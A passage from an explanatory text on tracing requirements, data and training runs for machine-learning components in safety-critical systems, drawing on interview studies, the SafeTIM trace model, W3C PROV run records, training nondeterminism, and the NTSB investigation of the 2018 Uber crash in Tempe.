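Simulated data also made several traces easier than they would be on a real road. The simulators supplied the correct position of every pedestrian and sign, so nobody had to label them by hand and risk mistakes. SMIRK's scripts recorded the exact distance, speed and direction of each figure. A team with real footage would have to estimate or label these features and deal with background objects it hadn't chosen to include. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over to a real car, but think the data and deployment stages would change the most.

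The industrial partners were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, and legal discussions threatened to stall the work. The team removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what so that it could finish a public safety case.

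## What studies of practice and accident investigations show

The SMIRK and runway-sign teams wrote their own requirements and generated most of their own images, whereas engineers in companies often inherit requirements, footage and sometimes a finished model. Little research has been published on how these engineers trace what they inherit, and much of it consists of small interview studies and document reviews.

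### What engineers say about data requirements

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with ten people, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Eight worked for five companies, including a carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm. The other two were academics who had worked on machine learning in industry. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 challenges.

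One of these challenges is that data selection is disconnected from requirements. One interviewee gave the example of a requirement that images contain a road, which doesn't specify what kind. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten interviewees blamed a lack of requirements for data variety and a lack of criteria for completeness. Teams fall back on habits that nobody has properly documented.

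Aravantinos and Diehl thought that engineers could at least link the requirement to the data. The interviews suggest that some companies lack even this link. A domain coverage model would give the pedestrian detector's engineers a place to record that 30% of their images show night, but they would still have to find out whether 30% is enough.

Heyn and colleagues also report that the operational design domain (ODD) can depend on the available data, although engineers are supposed to choose the data to fit the ODD. If the detector's engineers have hardly any images of fog, they could exclude fog from the ODD. That is legitimate if the car stays out of fog. But excluding fog will make the trace from the ODD to the data look complete, because the engineers defined the ODD to fit the data they had.

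Five interviewees said the safety standards their companies use give no suitable guidance for developing ML models. For instance, ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults but has no equivalent guidance for software that is right only most of the time. This complaint may be out of date, since the interviews took place before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared in 2024.

Ten interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The researchers also relied on contacts at each company to suggest interviewees, and those contacts may have favored colleagues who had something to say about the subject.

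### Traces in real safety files

In *Safety Evidence Traceability* (2014), Nair, de la Vara and colleagues worked out which traces a safety project needs and then looked for them in real documents. They drew on a review of 216 publications and a survey with 52 participants to produce SafeTIM, a model with ten kinds of trace. Some are familiar, such as links between versions of an artifact, or between an artifact and the activity that produced it.

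SafeTIM's most useful idea is that an artifact becomes evidence only when somebody uses it to support a particular claim, and the same artifact can count for one claim and against another. For example, version 14 of the pedestrian detector finds 94% of pedestrians by day and 64% at night, so its test report supports the claim that the detector works in daylight and challenges the claim that it works after dark. In SafeTIM, engineers would record two separate links from the report and label one "support". They would put the "challenge" label on a link between the night result and whatever evidence they had offered in the detector's favour, because that label applies between two pieces of evidence for the same claim.

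Nair and colleagues checked the model against documents from one car project and two railway projects. The documents contained every kind of element in the model, though sometimes only implicitly. One hazard log had over 500 entries and over 2,500 traces from safety requirements to six other types of artifact. A typical railway project of this type has around 10,000 requirements.

However, they found no counter-evidence in any of the three projects. They suspect this is because they saw the final documents, after teams had presumably removed or resolved any counter-evidence. They still recommend recording it, to guard against confirmation bias.

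This matters more for a learned component, because its test results nearly always include failures. In the SMIRK project, for example, the misses on the construction worker counted against the requirement to recognise people whatever their appearance. A reader can work this out from the published results, but no trace links the misses to the requirement.

Several of the study's authors worked for companies that build or certify such systems, which gave them access to the documents but also a stake in the model. They checked only that the model could describe existing files, not whether using it helps anyone. The projects predate the wide use of neural networks in safety-critical products. The study warned that teams may keep only the traces they need for compliance because tracing takes so much time, and this warning probably still applies.

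### A record of one training run

Software can automate much of this work for the training pipeline. It usually starts with a content hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one pixel of an image gives a different hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same hash.

To identify a whole dataset, a tool hashes every image and label file, lists the hashes, and then hashes the list. If an annotator adds a missing box to training image 48,213, the hash of that label file changes, and so does the hash of the list. An engineer can compare the old and new lists to see which file changed. A name like "street scenes, final version" doesn't protect against unnoticed changes, because somebody can edit the files and keep the name.

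A run log then records what went into a training run and what came out. A model registry is a catalogue of the resulting models, with their status (in testing, deployed or withdrawn) and a link to the run behind each one. For version 14 of the pedestrian detector, a minimal record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
run:               0147, started 2026-03-02 08:14 UTC by A. Lind
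code:              commit 9f2c1e7
dataset:           street-scenes v12, hash 4be1...a07c
split:             train/validation/test lists, hash 77d0...19e4
configuration:     learning rate 0.001, 40 epochs, seed 17
environment:       container image, hash c2a8...5f31; 4 GPUs, model X
starting weights:  supplier's backbone v3, hash e90b...66d2
output:            detector v14, hash 18fc...b3a9
validation:        91% of pedestrians found
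```

Different tools store these fields under different names, so the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a common vocabulary, PROV, in 2013. It has three main types. An entity is an item such as the dataset or the weights, an activity is something that happens over time, such as the run, and an agent is whoever is responsible, here the engineer, A. Lind. Fixed relations connect them: the run *used* the dataset, the weights *were generated by* the run, and the run *was associated with* the engineer.

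With this record, an assessor could do the following:

- check that the weights in the car are the ones that run 0147 produced, by hashing the file in the car
- find out whether anyone has changed the dataset since the run, if the company still has it
- look up the 30,000 night images, provided that somebody has tagged them
- list every other model trained on the same dataset, if the company logs all its runs.

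PROV also has a relation for recording that one entity *was derived from* another. An engineer could correctly use it to link the detector to each of its 100,000 training images, but the links would look the same whether an image had shaped the detector's behaviour at night or made no difference. The assessor also couldn't learn from the record whether the labels are right, whether the engineers made other attempts without logging them, or why the detector misses 36% of pedestrians at night. The assessor couldn't even tell that it misses them, because the only score in the record is an average.

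### Identical runs and different models

A record of the data, code and settings used in training is not always enough to reproduce a model's weights. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) repeated identical training runs with six networks and three datasets. Accuracy differed between runs by up to 10.8 percentage points, even after they excluded weak models.

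Part of the difference comes from deliberate randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Engineers can keep these the same by recording the seed and reusing it. But when Pham and colleagues kept them the same, accuracy still differed by up to 2.9 percentage points.

The remaining variation arises because computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. As noted earlier, these differences compound during training.

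For an assessor, the 2.9 points matter less than the difference in accuracy on a single class, which reached 52.4 points even with the seeds fixed. This was the most extreme case in the experiments, but it shows that average accuracy can be stable while accuracy on one part of the data varies widely. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, where overall accuracy hardly changed but performance on some parts of the data was far more sensitive. Safety requirements are often about such parts, like pedestrians at night.

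The same dataset and configuration can produce a range of networks, and the car runs just one of them. Aravantinos and Diehl say the learning configuration should determine the weights uniquely, but this is possible only if the configuration includes the hardware, the library versions and the order of the arithmetic. A test report applies to one file of weights, so engineers who retrain the network need a new report, even if only the date in the record has changed.

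Variation between training runs also makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable. Suppose the detector's miss rate at night has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across identical runs. The engineers add 5,000 night images, retrain once, and the rate falls by 3 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so chance could easily explain the improvement. With ten runs on each side, the difference between the averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and a fall of 3 points would be fairly strong evidence that the images had helped.

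Engineers can force the software to do its arithmetic in a fixed order. Zhuang and colleagues found that the overhead of doing so depended heavily on the network and the hardware, reaching as much as 746%, 241% and 196% on three different graphics processors. Even with a fixed order, the software may give different results on another machine. PyTorch, a widely used training library, doesn't guarantee the same results across versions or platforms, according to its documentation.

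Deterministic training is worthwhile if an outsider has to verify the record or if the engineers want to use a method like MAGIC. But it doesn't make the detector better at finding people, and a deterministic run is just as likely as any other to get an unlucky random draw.

### Models that somebody else trained

The record for version 14 includes a line for starting weights from a supplier. Most teams start a vision network from a "backbone" already trained on a large collection of photographs, then continue training it on their own images. The integrator (the company that builds the backbone into its product) may have no access to the original photographs.

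Commercial secrecy is one reason some engineers can't inspect the models they use. One engineer told Heyn and colleagues that a network was a black box and added, "That's not our choice", because the supplier didn't want to reveal the details. Four interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding restrictive protection of intellectual property, but they knew of no studies on how much such protection affects people's ability to argue that a model is safe.

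The detector's engineers can still record the hash, version and supplier of the backbone, along with whatever the supplier has published about its data. They can also keep full records of their own images, their training runs and every test on the combined network. If the supplier later withdraws the backbone, the engineers can find the products that contain it.

The engineers lose more than the first link in the chain. Shah and colleagues found that general pretraining can remove one shortcut and introduce another, so some of the detector's weaknesses may come from photographs that its engineers will never see. The engineers also can't show that their test is independent of the training data. If they test on public street scenes, the supplier may have trained on the same scenes, which would make the score too high. Keeping the test images away from their own developers, as Durand and colleagues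 did, does not prevent this. A simple remedy is to test on images recorded after the supplier released the weights.

Assessors have dealt with undocumented components before. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, covers "software of unknown provenance", which includes older software without adequate development records. A manufacturer may use such software if it identifies the exact version, states what the software has to do in the device, and reviews any list of known faults the supplier publishes. The engineers could apply the first two steps to a backbone without much trouble. The third is harder, because such lists describe specific errors in code and may not include a tendency to miss people in dark clothes. EASA's allowance for outside data, described earlier, is a similar concession.

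Interviewees told Heyn and colleagues that companies tend to base their safety arguments on monitors, like the one that compares the two runway-sign networks, rather than on the model itself. One interviewee objected that this moves safety from the model to the monitor, when it should come from both. Monitors also need computing power, which is scarce in a car, and they can reject correct detections, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did.

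### The Tempe crash, traced backwards

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published the system's log in unusual detail, so outsiders can try to trace a fatal output back to its origin.

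According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the probable cause of the crash was that the operator in the driver's seat didn't watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture. The investigators therefore didn't need to explain every decision the software made, but readers can use their account to trace its behavior back several steps.

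The car didn't brake hard. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second when it detected an emergency that needed more than this, so that the operator could take over or a false alarm could pass. If full braking still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the system by design only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

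The system detected the emergency too late, only 1.2 seconds before impact. Until then, it had predicted that the object would stay out of the car's way, or had generated a plan to steer around it.

**The system predicted the wrong path.** It gave each object a likely goal according to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally continue along that lane, and an "other" object would stay where it was. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road.

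**The class kept changing.** The log shows this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar, as are all the rest) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and standing still |
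| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that didn't consider jaywalkers. This explains why the system predicted the wrong path, but not really why it assigned the wrong class. The NTSB's more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the system could predict a path for someone away from a crosswalk if it consistently detected a pedestrian. The system must therefore have been able to classify people as pedestrians in such places.

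It may have failed to do so here because the training data contained few people pushing bicycles, or because annotators labelled them inconsistently. The fault could also lie in the rules for combining lidar, radar and cameras, which gave some sensors priority over others. Neither report contains the evidence to choose between these explanations. The *Vehicle Automation Report* doesn't mention training data, and the final report's account of the driving system doesn't describe any. The final report mentions machine learning only to make the general point that developers should expect errors.

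The reports do identify the software version, but its last character is the letter "l" in the final report and the digit "1" in the technical one. This is probably a typing error and made no difference to the investigation, but a content hash would have identified the software more reliably.

The backward trace thus reaches design decisions but not the data. That is enough to find the software's failure to account for jaywalkers. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the investigators that they met them routinely. The test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If engineers had listed jaywalking as a hazard and traced it to the software, they could have seen that no part of the path prediction dealt with it. They would have needed only ordinary two-way traceability, not knowledge of how the classifier had learned. But Uber's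 self-driving division had no formal safety plan or safety department at the time, so it is unclear who would have kept such a list.

The crash is also relevant to using monitors instead of traces. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

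Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software in a simulation. It reported that the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to prevent the crash. By then, Uber had changed the software to treat crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians and to stop discarding earlier positions, among other changes. Because the simulation tested all of these together, it can't show which of them corrected the classification, or whether new training data played any part.

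Uber could have separated the causes by running the same sensor data through the original software and changing one thing at a time. If the old classifier still failed under the new rules for combining sensors, the training data would have become a more likely explanation. The engineers could then have counted the training examples of people pushing bicycles, used attribution scores to look for labelling errors, and retrained the classifier with more such examples. They would have needed the exact dataset and configuration used for the version in the car.
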